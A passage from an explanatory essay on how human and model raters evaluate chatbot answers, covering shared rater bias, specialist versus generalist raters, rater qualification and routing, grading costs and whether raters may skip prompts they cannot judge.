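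The lay raters' overall opinions of the replies are more worrying for anyone who relies on preference ratings. In a larger set of about 9,000 replies rated by two AI models, the friend's replies agreed with the user's account of events more often than the therapist's did, by 13 percentage points. Yet the lay raters found the friend and the therapist about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. As with Arena's votes and factuality, the ratings people gave freely reflected little of a property that specialists might care about. Chi and colleagues add that such agreement is sometimes appropriate, and that they didn't measure whether it harmed anyone.

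### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Hiring more raters, the usual remedy for unreliable ones, reduces random errors such as misreading a sentence or clicking too fast, but not errors that most raters share, such as trusting the longer or more confident answer.

Suppose raters score an answer on a scale, a bias they share shifts the ratings by *b* points, and their individual errors are independent with variance σ². The expected squared error of the average of *k* ratings is *b*² + σ²/*k*. Adding raters shrinks the second term towards zero but does not change the first.

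Adding raters makes a majority vote more consistent, but it also makes the vote less accurate if each rater is more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose that, for one cardiology prompt in the evaluation of A and B, B's answer is correct and A's is wrong. If each generalist independently has a 60 percent chance of choosing B, the majority is right 73 percent of the time with nine raters and 85 percent with 25. But suppose A's answer is longer and more assured, and each generalist has only a 40 percent chance of choosing B. The majority is then right 27 percent of the time with nine raters and 15 percent with 25.

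Agreement among the raters doesn't show which kind of error is present. In the emotional-support study, the reliability of a single lay rater was 0.29 for soothing and 0.08 for endorsing. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of *k* raters as *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), where *r* is the reliability of one. Reaching 0.8 would take 10 lay raters for soothing and 46 for endorsing, though the second number is very rough because the study's data are consistent with a reliability of zero. Even with 46 raters, a reliability of 0.8 would mean only that another 46 lay people would give similar averages, and both panels could overlook what the counselling-trained raters saw.

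The workers in the National Archives experiment seem to have shared an error. Their figure for engine B was 63 percent, compared with the expert's 51 percent. If they had made mistakes at random, calling relevant pages irrelevant as often as the reverse, the errors would have nearly cancelled and the two figures would have been close. The workers must have leaned towards calling B's results relevant, and averaging the judgments of about ten workers per query didn't remove that bias.

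The workers also made random errors. The more they disagreed with each other about a query, the further their average was from the expert's judgment, with a correlation of 0.54. Disagreement is therefore a useful sign that a prompt needs a better-qualified rater. Raters can also agree because they share an error, so agreement is a weaker sign that a prompt doesn't need one.

Raters may have been systematically wrong about a real change to Google's search engine, which Chouldechova and Mease tested in their sixth experiment. Earlier human ratings of the change had been fairly negative, while measurements of live traffic were much closer to neutral. In the experiment, raters who judged other people's queries were again negative, but those who judged their own were roughly neutral. If the traffic data were right, collecting more ratings from people judging others' queries would only have made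 Google more confident in the wrong conclusion. The researchers admit that the case can't convince outsiders, because they could not disclose the change or the traffic data.

Shared error matters most when it affects the systems unequally. If raters prefer longer answers, that does little to the order of two systems whose answers are equally long and fluent, but it helps a wordier system on every prompt where the raters can't check the content. *The Effect of Assessor Errors on IR System Evaluation* (Carterette and Soboroff, 2010) examined search tests in which some judges made large, systematic errors. The errors had little effect on the average scores but could change the rankings a great deal. That fits with the stable rankings at TREC and in the 2025 re-judging if the disagreements there were mostly scattered and not systematic.

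Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, offer a method for dividing a budget between more items and more raters per item to make results reproducible. The method suits random error, but evaluators who plan only for reproducibility can miss errors that raters share. A shared preference for confident answers, for example, would produce highly reproducible results. Replacing people with AI models doesn't guarantee independent errors, because models can share mistakes too, as Kohli (2026) warns in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*.

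The only direct check on generalists' ratings is to have specialists rate some of the same answers. In a comparison of two chatbots, A and B, the direction of the generalists' errors matters as well as their number. If generalists disagree with cardiologists on 30 of 100 pairs, with 15 errors favouring each chatbot, the win rate is unchanged. If 25 favour A and 5 favour B, A's win rate is 20 points too high.

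### What generalists judge well

Google defended its 2024 rule by saying that raters without expertise can still judge style and format. Wu and Aji's experiment, which varied factual errors and language errors separately, supports this for language. Among the 100-word answers, the crowd workers gave correct, well-written ones 1091 points, those with spelling mistakes 1041 and those with grammatical mistakes 1015. The order was the same for the 50-word answers, and the group with master's degrees ranked the three kinds in that order at both lengths.

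The crowd was much less sensitive to factual errors than the better-educated group. Several major errors, such as advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day, lowered a 100-word answer's score by 66 points with the crowd and 270 with the better-educated group. Grammatical mistakes lowered it by 76 points with the crowd, slightly more than the factual errors did, and by 54 with the other group. Among the 50-word answers, the crowd even scored those with one minor factual error above the fully correct ones.

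There is less direct evidence on format and instruction following, since none of these experiments tested either on its own. The closest is the National Archives test, where half the queries were searches for a particular page. A rater can check such a result against the request in almost the same way as checking whether an answer is in Spanish. Crowd and expert ratings agreed more on these queries than on subject searches. For engine B, the correlation between their precision scores was 0.79 on page searches and 0.52 on subject searches. For engine A, it was 0.47 on page searches and roughly zero on subject searches.

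Some questions about instruction following need a specialist, though. Suppose a user asks how to adjust a drug dose for a patient with failing kidneys, and wants an answer in plain English, under 100 words, that uses the Cockcroft–Gault formula for kidney function. Any rater can count the words and judge whether the English is plain, but checking whether the answer applied the formula correctly requires specialist knowledge. An evaluator can split such prompts into separate requirements and accept a generalist's rating only on those that take no expertise to check.

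Clarity depends on the reader. If the answer is for patients, a layperson's report of getting lost in the second paragraph is useful evidence, and a cardiologist may not notice the problem. If the answer is for cardiologists, the layperson's confusion means little. Tone is similar. Lay raters in the emotional-support study identified the role GPT-5.6 had been playing 48 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance, mostly because they recognised the therapist role. They noticed the tone of the replies more easily than some of what the replies did.

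Rating each quality on its own scale is a sensible way to keep this good information apart from guesses, but it doesn't give raters the knowledge they lack. When Wu and Aji had their judges rate accuracy, helpfulness and language independently, GPT-4's judgments improved, especially on accuracy, but the crowd workers' did not improve significantly. A generalist asked to rate truthfulness separately may still base that rating on how the answer reads.

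Generalists might be able to judge more replies if they were asked more specific questions. For health answers, Metwally and McDuff (2025), in *A scalable framework for evaluating health language models*, describe a more precise checklist that saves time and raises agreement between raters. The paper of the same name calls the checklist's items "Boolean", meaning that the rater answers yes or no. A generalist who can't judge whether a reply about heart drugs is safe may well be able to say whether it tells the patient to have her kidneys tested. Somebody with medical training still has to know that the question belongs on the list. Agreement would also be higher if every rater missed the same omission, so specialists should rate some of the same replies before an evaluator relies on generalists with a checklist.

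## Qualifying raters and matching them to prompts

Qualified coverage counts only ratings from people who know the prompt's field, so an evaluator needs to establish who does. Asking the raters is cheapest. The evaluator can also check their degrees and work history, test their knowledge of the field, or mix gold questions, which have known answers, into their work. Each method misses something, so combining them makes sense.

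### How well people judge their own competence

Evaluators who don't hire raters based on self-reported expertise still rely on self-report when they let raters skip or flag prompts. A rater who skips or flags a cardiology prompt is reporting on their own knowledge, and raters who misjudge what they know will skip and flag the wrong prompts.

People's judgments of their own ability are weak evidence of how well they perform. In *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?*, Zell and Krizan (2014) combined 22 meta-analyses that compared self-ratings with measured performance. The average correlation was 0.29, so self-ratings accounted for about 8 percent of the variation in performance. The correlation was higher when people rated a specific ability and when the task was familiar or simple. An evaluator will therefore learn more by asking "Could you check a drug dose for a patient with failing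 kidneys?" than by asking "How well do you know medicine?"

Professional training doesn't ensure accurate self-assessment. *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence* (Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues, 2006) found little, no, or an inverse relationship in 13 of 20 comparisons between doctors' self-assessments and outside measures. In several studies, the least skilled doctors and the most confident ones assessed themselves least accurately.

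*Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999) tested students on humour, grammar and logic. Those in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but estimated that they were at the 62nd. Part of that gap is a statistical artefact, because someone near the bottom has little room to guess too low. Whatever the cause, some of the raters who most need to skip a prompt will see no reason to.

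Confidence in a single answer can mislead too. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1977), in *Do Those Who Know More Also Know More about How Much They Know?*, asked people whether drawings were by European or Asian children. Participants were right 53 percent of the time, barely above chance, but their average confidence was 68 percent. A rule such as "skip if you are less than 60 percent sure" would have let many of these guesses through. The Mechanical Turk workers in the National Archives test, who were almost as confident as the expert, may also have been overconfident.

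An evaluator can easily check for overclaiming by adding a few invented terms to a recruitment form and asking applicants which terms they know. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015) found that people who considered themselves knowledgeable about personal finance were more likely to claim familiarity with invented financial terms.

Self-reported expertise is most useful for ruling raters out. Raters who say they know no cardiology are probably right, so the evaluator can skip testing them, but the evaluator still needs to test those who claim to know it.

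### Credentials, and who is using them

A medical licence or law degree shows that a rater once met a profession's standard, but not that their knowledge covers a given prompt. A dermatologist may not have treated a heart patient for years, and a lawyer trained in Germany may be no better than a layperson at judging an answer on Indian adjudication orders. Evaluators should therefore record each rater's specialty, how recently they practised, and, where it matters, their jurisdiction.

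Credentials also don't show whether someone is good at rating. An experienced cardiologist may mark down a correct answer for recommending a treatment they dislike, or skim a long answer at the end of a shift.

The vendor may also fail to enforce its own requirements. Inc. reported in June 2025, in *Scale AI's Spam, Security Woes Plagued the Company While Serving Google*, that unqualified contributors had got into a Scale AI programme that was supposed to supply Google with work from experts. According to internal documents seen by Inc., some of them submitted what project staff called spam. Scale disputed the story and said that it had safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers. Even on Scale's account, unqualified people were doing the work, and the customer depended on the vendor to notice.

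Accounts can also change hands after a check. Business Insider reported in 2025 on Facebook groups where people offered to sell contractor accounts for AI training work. Someone who buys a doctor's account also gets the doctor's credentials. Repeated identity checks and live interviews make this harder, but an evaluator who buys ratings from a vendor should ask what checks the vendor runs after the first day. The evaluator can also reasonably ask for each rater's specialty and examination result, without names, alongside the ratings.

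### Examinations and gold questions

An examination tests how well candidates rate answers. For cardiology, an evaluator might ask specialists to prepare 100 answers, some good and some with known faults, such as a missing warning about kidney function. Candidates rate these answers, and the evaluator admits those whose ratings agree with the specialists' often enough.

The number of questions matters as much as the pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is 70 percent agreement with the reference answers, and in the long run one candidate would agree 60 percent of the time and another 80 percent. On a test of 20 questions, the weaker candidate passes 25 percent of the time and the stronger one fails 9 percent of the time. With 100 questions, the weaker candidate passes about 2.5 percent of the time and the stronger one almost always passes.

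*PLLuM* (2025), which presents a family of Polish language models, describes a pilot round in which annotators rated and ranked 100 samples that experts had already labeled. The annotators then received individual reports and discussed their errors in groups. Only those whose agreement with the experts met the project's thresholds went on to the actual annotation.

Practice can considerably raise raters' agreement with experts. In *When Reviews Disagree* (2026), a study of contradictions between scientific peer reviews, annotators trained in repeated rounds and discussed their errors with experts after each one. From the third round on, most of them matched the experts on at least 70 percent of the contradictions, where a match required the right passages and severity level. An evaluator who tests candidates only once, before any training, may turn away people who would soon have become good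 raters.

Candidates may agree more with the reference answers after training only because they have learned how the examiners apply the scale, not because they know more about the field. If the reference answers come from one specialist, candidates can also score higher by sharing that person's habits. And if 70 percent of the reference answers have the same score, a candidate can pass by giving that score every time, so the evaluator should balance the scores or correct for chance agreement.

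An examination tests a rater on one day, while gold questions are spread through the work and may catch a rater who has become careless or handed the account to someone else. They suit large volumes of simple tasks better than specialist work. A cardiologist might rate 20 prompts, five of them gold questions. One who is right 70 percent of the time would have a 17 percent chance of getting all five right, and one who is right 90 percent of the time would have only a 59 percent chance. Five questions can expose someone guessing at random, but they can't reliably separate a mediocre specialist from a good one.

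Gold questions also need undisputed answers, so they tend to be easier than the prompts that cause problems in practice. A rater who secretly pastes everything into a chatbot may also do very well on them.

### Four schemes in use

POLLUX, a benchmark for Russian-language models, combines several of these checks. In *Eye of Judgement*, Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues (2025) describe ten expert panels for areas such as literature, journalism, law and business, science, translation and programming, plus a crowd panel for criteria that need no expertise. They looked for people with a relevant education, practical experience in the field and some familiarity with language models. Their examples include university lecturers, published early-career scientists and lawyers with substantial practical experience.

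The panels trained annotators on good texts, bad texts and borderline cases, with short instructions on how to reason about the hard ones. Each panel's supervisor then set an exam with reference answers, and candidates needed a match of 0.7 to pass. Where a score differed from the reference, the supervisor read the candidate's comments to judge how serious the difference was. This is sensible because a candidate can have a defensible reason for giving a 1 where the reference score is 2.

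POLLUX assigned criteria to panels instead of having one person judge the whole answer. For an answer to a legal prompt, the law panel might judge the use of terminology while the crowd checked for excessive repetition. There were 66 criteria, about 16 of which applied to a typical answer, and raters gave a score and a written reason for each one that applied. Dividing the criteria this way is practical because it asks generalists only for the judgments they make well. Some criteria that look simple still went to specialists. Expert panels judged whether an answer met the user's formal requirements, and editors judged spelling and grammar.

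Three other evaluations, all from 2025, relied on different kinds of specialists. For GDPval, OpenAI recruited professionals to write tasks from their own occupations and to compare the work of models and people without knowing which was which. SciArena, run by the Allen Institute for AI with university partners, had researchers ask scientific questions and choose between two answers with citations. For HealthBench, also by OpenAI, doctors mostly wrote criteria for judging answers, and GPT-4.1 then applied them.

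| Scheme | Specialists | Checks | Fields covered | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POLLUX | Ten expert panels | Education, experience, examination | Russian writing, law, science, translation, code and others | 0.88 on average, crowd criteria included |
| GDPval | Professionals with at least 4 years' experience, 14 on average | Interview, background check, training and quiz | 44 occupations in nine sectors of the US economy | 71% |
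| SciArena | 102 researchers in its first phase | At least two peer-reviewed papers, an hour's training | Natural sciences, healthcare, engineering, humanities and social sciences | Weighted kappa of 0.76 |
| HealthBench | 262 doctors | Medical practice | 26 specialties, with experience in 60 countries | Varied by theme |

The agreement figures are on different scales and can't rank the schemes.

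SciArena avoids much of the work of matching people to prompts, because the researcher who asks a question also judges the answers. That researcher knows the field and, unlike another specialist, also knows the purpose of the question. The drawback is that the sample contains only what these researchers chose to ask. An evaluator who wants to study the public's questions can't use this method, because the people asking them usually aren't specialists.

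GDPval has the most demanding recruitment of the four, but its published set of 220 tasks has only five per occupation. As with the five cardiology prompts in the example of A and B, five tasks are far too few to support a claim about any one occupation, however good the graders are.

### When specialists disagree

A specialist's rating of a specialist prompt is better evidence than a layperson's, but it can still be wrong. In GDPval, experts in the same occupation agreed with each other 71 percent of the time. Suppose that one of two answers is better and that each expert independently picks it with probability *p*. Two experts then agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Agreement of 71 percent corresponds to a *p* of about 0.82, so on these assumptions a single expert would pick the wrong answer nearly one time in five. This is only a rough guide to GDPval, because graders could also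 declare ties and some pairs may have had no better answer.

How much experts agree depends heavily on what they are judging. In POLLUX, the literature panel's agreement was 0.90 on both metre and rhyme, but 0.78 on dramatic structure and 0.75 on the quality of dialogue. Agreement on an answer's general impression was lower still, at 0.71, even though five people rated it. Agreement probably varies in a similar way in medicine, from high on a dose that anyone can check against a formula to lower on how hard to push a reluctant patient towards surgery.

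Some disagreement reflects real differences in professional judgment. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tried to make a small language model reproduce the scores that nine experts gave to business proposals. Given only the task description, the model matched one expert's exact scores 34 percent of the time and another's 2 percent. Averaging the experts' scores would have hidden the large differences in how they scored. Novelty and market size are more open to opinion than drug interactions, so experts in other fields may vary less.

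Evaluators should have at least two specialists rate each specialist prompt and send disagreements to a third. They should also report how often the specialists agreed. If cardiologists split evenly on which of two answers is better, a tie may be the most accurate result.

A project may find only two raters, but it can still check whether their disagreements affect its results. Martynov and colleagues used two experts per criterion because their panels were too small for more. The experts disagreed on 15,300 of the 159,632 items in the final data (9.6 percent), but removing those items didn't change the ranking of the models.

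### Getting prompts to the right people

Once prompts have field labels and raters have checked specialties, an evaluator can set up routing, a procedure that decides who receives each prompt. A workable version has four steps:

1. Label each prompt with its field, and with a specialty where that matters. A question about the tax treatment of a medical device needs two labels and perhaps two raters.
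2. Offer it only to raters who have passed the check for that field.
3. Set a waiting limit, after which the system stops relying on the usual pool.
4. Escalate the prompt to a supervisor, who can approach a second vendor, recruit someone directly or record that no qualified rater was available.

The system should never return an expired prompt to the general queue without telling anyone. If it did, laypeople would rate cardiology prompts whenever there weren't enough cardiologists, and the coverage figure would still be 100%. If specialists can pick prompts freely, they may leave the difficult ones to expire.

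The waiting limit has to suit the time that qualified raters have available. In the evaluation of A and B, each of the ten specialist fields has 20 prompts. If two cardiologists each rate every cardiology prompt and each rating takes an hour, the work takes 40 hours, or four weeks if each cardiologist can spare five hours a week. A two-day limit would send nearly all the prompts to the supervisor, while a four-week limit would delay the result to cover 2 percent of the sample. If there is time for only ten of the 20 prompts, the evaluator should choose them at random so that they still represent the field.

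Evaluators can also route prompts by criteria other than field. The Polish project described in *PLLuM* sent every prompt on a controversial, toxic or adversarial topic to staff affiliated with NASK, a research institute, who had extra training in ethics and safety. Evaluators can do the same with prompts that require specific consent from the rater.

When specialists' time is short, it is best spent on the items that other raters are most likely to get wrong. In *Mix and Match*, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2018) tested this idea on two sets of search results judged by both crowd workers and trusted NIST assessors, who were not necessarily specialists in each topic. The crowd's majority vote matched the NIST judgment 65 percent of the time in one set and 80 percent in the other.

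The researchers split the judgments between NIST assessors and the crowd, then compared the resulting ranking of search systems with the ranking from NIST judgments alone. They aimed for a Kendall's τ of 0.9, at which the two rankings order 95 percent of pairs of systems the same way. When they gave the assessors the topics on which the crowd disagreed most with NIST, they reached the target with NIST assessors making 55 percent of the judgments in the first set and 15 to 20 percent in the second.

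Those savings depend on information that no evaluator has in advance. The researchers identified the topics with the most disagreement by using the NIST judgments that the method was supposed to avoid collecting. They also tried a practical rule that sent the assessors the pages search systems had ranked highest, because these affect the scores most. This rule beat a random split in the data set with the better crowd workers, but not consistently in the other.

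In chatbot evaluations, the label "this answer takes training to judge" is meant to predict where generalist raters will make errors. How much it saves depends on how well it predicts them, which is another reason to have specialists check a random batch of the prompts labelled "everyday".

Kutlu and colleagues also compared majority voting with the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each rater's reliability from the pattern of agreement among raters and gives reliable raters more weight. Dawid–Skene raised the weaker crowd's accuracy from 65 to 70 percent, but the stronger crowd's only from 80 to 81 percent. The method helps when some raters are much better than others, but it can't correct an error that most raters share, because their agreement makes them appear reliable.

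### What specialists cost

Specialist ratings are expensive mostly because they take a long time. The POLLUX raters spent an average of 3.1 minutes on each criterion and 50 minutes on a whole answer. The final data took 24,447 hours and cost $262,316, or an average of $10.73 an hour.

Specialists recruited in the United States cost far more. TechCrunch reported in October 2025 that contractors for Mercor, one of the brokers, earned more than $85 an hour on average. At that rate, the hours spent on POLLUX would have cost about $2.1 million. GDPval's graders averaged over an hour per comparison. If the specialist comparisons between A and B took an hour each, two ratings for all 200 prompts would cost $34,000 at $85 an hour, before the broker's fee and any third opinions.

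$34,000 may be a reasonable price for a company that spends millions on a model and wants to know whether the model gives safe medical answers, but it may be an academic group's whole budget. Such a group can leave out some fields and say so. Its claim will then be narrower but better supported than one based on a small sample from every field.

Paying for specialists doesn't always secure enough of them in time. The experts on POLLUX's panels for technical problems and question answering were available only briefly, so Martynov and colleagues ran 800 of the 2,100 prompts on three models instead of all seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's published average is 0.06 points higher than GPT-4o's on a scale from 0 to 2, but GPT-4o's average includes nine task types that Claude was not tested on, and GPT-4o did well on most of them. In a simple average over the 26 task types that both models attempted, Claude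 leads by about 0.1. Any evaluation that drops specialist prompts for only some models can skew its overall scores in the same way.

### When no specialist is available

An evaluator who can't get a specialist to rate every answer may still be able to get one to write criteria for a good answer. For HealthBench, doctors wrote 48,562 criteria covering 5,000 conversations. Once the criteria exist, the developer can use them to test each new model without asking the doctors again.

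An answer can satisfy every item on a list of criteria and still contain a dangerous suggestion that its author didn't foresee. When Lin and colleagues added the experts' own descriptions of their criteria to what the model had learned about them, its match with the experts' scores got worse for seven of the nine experts. The researchers suggest that some expert judgment is hard to put into words. The small model may also have made poor use of the descriptions, which the experts wrote only after scoring.

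A language model is the cheapest choice for applying the criteria, and with good criteria it can do about as well as a layperson. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND report by Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), compared model graders with people on 48 biology questions. Three biologists with doctorates had graded the answers against a list of 1 to 22 required points per question. The researchers measured how far other graders' scores were from the biologists' average, as a share of the scale.

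GPT-4.1 was off by 12 percent on average, and three research assistants with at most introductory college biology were off by 19 percent. After the researchers allowed for differences between individual graders, the gap shrank to 1.5 percentage points and was not statistically significant. The model cost less than a thousandth as much. The lists of required points already contained much of the expertise, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4.1 could have judged the answers without those lists.

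The choice of model mattered more than elaborate instructions. Claude 3.5 Haiku, given the same rubric in the same way, was off by 26 percent, worse than the assistants. Across four benchmarks, giving the model the whole rubric in one prompt, the simplest method, usually worked as well as or better than rewriting the rubric or dividing it up. Dev and colleagues advise developers to check model graders against experts in the field before using them.

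Models have done worse at applying experts' guidelines to specialist documents. *Are Expert-Level Language Models Expert-Level Annotators?* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested four models on labelling tasks from finance, law and biomedicine. The best, GPT-4o, matched the experts' labels 68 percent of the time. A larger follow-up, *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), found that four standard models averaged between 64 and 69 percent across five sets of documents. They reached as much as 87 percent on contract clauses, but no more than 47 percent when labelling the function of passages in court decisions. Models trained to reason at length were rarely significantly better.

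The 2024 paper describes its models as 32 to 43 percent behind human experts, but this comparison treats the experts' final labels as perfect. An individual expert would sometimes disagree with those labels too, so the real gap is smaller. The models in both papers are well behind today's. The newest models may still trail experts in a particular field, but an evaluator can quickly check this against a few hundred expert labels.

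That test should include how the grader ranks the models, as well as how often it agrees with experts. On one part of the POLLUX benchmark, GPT-4o's scores correlated reasonably well with the experts' scores (0.67), but it ranked a Russian model called T-pro first of seven, while the experts ranked it sixth. DeepSeek-R1, also used as a grader, put T-pro first too. The differences between models were also much smaller in GPT-4o's scores. The experts scored Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.27 points above Llama 3.1, and GPT-4o scored it only 0.08 points above. The crowd in the National Archives test had likewise underestimated the gap between two search engines.

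In HealthBench, OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's grading with that of individual doctors on criteria that several doctors had agreed were important. The model did better than the average doctor on five of seven themes, which is good evidence that it can grade those criteria. But OpenAI also built some of the tested models, and models can favour their own answers. An evaluator comparing two models should therefore avoid a grader built by the developer of either.

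In mathematics, software can sometimes replace the specialist's check. A mathematician or a model writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program verifies every step. This saves the most time when there are more new proofs than specialists can read. A result without a formal proof still needs a person to check it.

A proof-checking program can confirm that a proof establishes its formal statement, but a specialist still has to check that the statement means what the manuscript claims and judge whether the result is new or interesting. That is much less work than checking a long proof line by line. Software tests similarly reduce the work of checking code, though they cover only the cases that somebody wrote down.

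Nothing comparable exists for most cardiology or tax questions. If the evaluator has no specialist, no expert-written criteria and no grader tested in that field, it should keep the prompt in its records and mark it as having no qualified rating. A generalist can still rate the style and format of the responses.

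## Choosing the rule on skipping

Labelling and routing keep most specialist prompts away from raters who can't judge them, but some will get through. A labelling model will mislabel some specialist prompts as everyday ones, and a cardiologist will occasionally open a prompt labelled "cardiology" that is really about anaesthesia. Raters need to know whether they may skip such prompts and whether they will lose money by doing so.

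People who favour mandatory rating tend to picture a rater who is dodging work, while those who favour opt-outs tend to picture a conscientious rater who is stuck. Any large workforce contains both, so an evaluator has to ask how each kind would behave under each rule.

### Arguments for mandatory rating

The main argument for forbidding skips is that it keeps hard prompts in the sample, which preserves the mix that the evaluator drew. In the evaluation of A and B, skipping every specialist prompt raised A's win rate from 56 to 60 percent. But a ban doesn't provide raters who can judge those prompts. If skips were allowed, the evaluator would at least see which prompts had no rating and could look for a specialist.

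A second argument is that raters will use skips to avoid slow work. Suppose a vendor pays $3 per rating. A rater earns $30 an hour on everyday prompts that take six minutes each, but $6 an hour on cardiology prompts that take half an hour to check. If skipping carries no penalty, a rater who needs the money will skip cardiology prompts, even those they can judge. If the vendor forbids skipping, the same rater can guess after two minutes and earn $90 an hour. The rater avoids the work either way, but forbidding skips removes the record of it, because a guess looks like any other rating.

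Google's argument about style and format is a good reason not to let raters skip a whole prompt, but it doesn't justify making them rate truthfulness.

Finally, ordinary users aren't experts either. In a study of preferences, that is reason enough to have non-experts rate specialist prompts, but the form should ask "Which answer would you rather have received?" instead of "Which answer is better?", because many raters will take the second question to be about accuracy. If the evaluator wants to know which answers are correct, checking them is more important because users are unlikely to catch the mistakes themselves.

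### Arguments for opt-outs

The first argument for opt-outs is that a forced guess looks like a real judgment in the data. Survey researchers have the same problem. Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, quote a message from a respondent who had answered "don't know" to a question about the US estate tax and was then asked again without that option. The respondent called the second answer "forced and therefore invalid," but most people don't tell researchers when an answer was forced.

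Opt-outs also let a prompt go to someone better, as the GlobalLogic contractor pointed out, provided that the project has specialists to receive it.

Some platforms go further and let raters choose their tasks. When Law, Bennett and Horvitz (2011) let people choose which search queries to judge, people chose queries on which they reported more expertise. That is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that their judgments were more accurate, because reported expertise is only loosely related to performance. Free choice also means that prompts nobody wants go unrated. Assigning prompts and allowing skips gives the evaluator more control, because every skip is recorded for a particular prompt.

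The last argument for allowing skips is that raters can reasonably refuse to vouch for something they can't check, even if their guess would have little effect on the average. A rater who marks an answer about a heart drug as accurate is telling the developer that it is accurate, and the developer may release a model partly because of such ratings. A defender of mandatory rating could reply that one rating decides nothing and that the rater can admit their ignorance in a note. That answers most of the worry if the form lets raters leave truthfulness blank, but if it requires a score, they have to assert something and then retract it in the comments.

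### Whether a way out invites low effort

Survey researchers have long argued over whether to offer a "don't know" option. Some think it encourages satisficing, doing just enough to get past a question instead of working out an answer. Others think most people who choose it don't know the answer and would make one up if the option weren't there.

The best-known evidence for the first view comes from Krosnick and colleagues, who in 2002 reported nine experiments on no-opinion options. According to Elkjær and Wlezien, the data came from face-to-face and telephone interviews conducted around 1990. Krosnick and colleagues concluded that the option discouraged people from forming and expressing an opinion, which reduced the number of usable answers without improving their quality. Many survey organisations follow their advice not to offer the option. The General Social Survey, a long-running survey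 of Americans, leaves "don't know" off opinion questions that people answer by themselves but lets them skip a question.

Elkjær and Wlezien tested the advice again online. They recruited 4,810 Americans through Prolific and asked whether they supported or opposed eight policies, such as a higher minimum wage and the estate tax. Half the respondents, chosen at random, saw a "don't know" option. The researchers told all respondents beforehand that they could leave questions blank.

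Without the visible "don't know" option, respondents left a question blank 10 times out of 19,240. With it, they chose "don't know" or skipped 2,868 times out of 19,240, or 15 percent. The share was between about 6 and 13 percent on most questions but reached 20 percent on capital gains tax and 38.5 percent on the estate tax. This suggests that permission to skip in a rating manual may have almost no effect unless the screen also has a button for it. It also means that a low skip rate doesn't prove that raters know the material.

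The researchers could also test the two views against each other. If people chose "don't know" only to save effort, their opinions would presumably resemble everyone else's, so removing the option would leave the balance of opinion unchanged. If they had no opinion, removing the option would make them guess and pull the result towards 50–50.

Without a "don't know" option, opinion across all respondents was only about 1 percentage point closer to an even split, the direction that guessing would predict, and the difference was not statistically significant. The effects were much larger among the 18 percent who knew least about politics. These respondents split almost evenly on whether to keep the estate tax when they had no "don't know" option, but only 39 percent of those who gave an opinion wanted to keep it when they had one, a difference of about 10 points. Without the option, their support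 for the abortion ruling Roe v. Wade was 7.2 points closer to an even split, and their support for an infrastructure bill was 5.6 points closer. On three of the eight questions, the least informed respondents didn't move in the predicted direction, so they may have relied on a rule of thumb instead of guessing at random.

The best-informed respondents also used the option, in about 10 percent of cases, but the balance of their opinions hardly changed. Elkjær and Wlezien take this as a sign that people who could have answered were satisficing. Both views therefore seem to be right about different people, which suggests that evaluators should treat a skip differently depending on what the rater knows. A cardiologist who skips a cardiology prompt should give a reason, because they may be avoiding work, but a tax lawyer who skips it probably doesn't know enough to judge it.

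The experiment also shows why asking people how sure they are doesn't fully replace an opt-out. On the estate tax, 79 percent of those who gave an opinion said they were fairly or extremely sure. But 38.5 percent chose "don't know" when they had that option, so some of the people without it must have claimed to be sure of an answer they wouldn't have given if they could have opted out.

The arguments for and against allowing skips apply differently to paid rating than to surveys. A survey researcher wants the respondent's own opinion, so a skipped question loses an answer that nobody else can supply. When a rater declines to judge whether a medical answer is true, another rater can judge it instead, perhaps better. If the prompt goes to someone qualified, the skip only delays the evaluation.

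Raters have more opportunity and more reason than survey respondents to misuse a skip option. A survey respondent spends a few minutes on a handful of questions, while a rater may see hundreds of prompts a week and will soon learn which button is quickest. Raters also depend on the work for their income, which can make them skip too much or too little.

### Time pressure, pay and job security

Reports about Google's raters suggest that many have little time to check anything. According to The Guardian's *How thousands of ‘overworked, underpaid’ humans train Google’s AI to seem smart*, GlobalLogic's raters earned $16 to $21 an hour and worked to gruelling deadlines. Ten of the raters complained that deadlines kept getting tighter, according to a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions*.

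The complaint predates the GlobalLogic rule. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* relays a Bloomberg report on contractors at Appen and Accenture who reviewed answers from Bard, as Google then called its chatbot. Some reportedly earned as little as $14 an hour and had to work very fast. These accounts come from worker interviews, so they don't establish how common the conditions were.

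Under such deadlines, raters who seem to make little effort may lack time. A rule that forbids skipping implicitly requires generalists to research the subject, which the deadline may make impossible. Even when there is enough time, using generalists instead of a specialist may save little money. Five generalists at $16 an hour who each spend half an hour on a cardiology prompt cost $40 in wages, while a specialist at $85 an hour costs $42.50 for the same half hour. The five generalists may also all miss the same thing.

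Job security matters too, because a rater who thinks managers count skips may guess to protect their record. GlobalLogic's raters had reason to worry. According to Fraizer's article in The Nation, employees released a letter in April 2025 demanding better pay parity and job security, and further layoffs followed that August. If raters are afraid to skip, they will guess as they would under a ban, while the evaluator believes they are free to decline. The rule should therefore state how a skip affects a rater's pay, deadline and quality score.

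### Paying raters to skip honestly

An evaluator can also design pay so that raters earn most by answering when they know and skipping when they don't. *Double or Nothing* (Shah and Zhou, 2014) presents such a rule for tasks in which every question has one correct answer.

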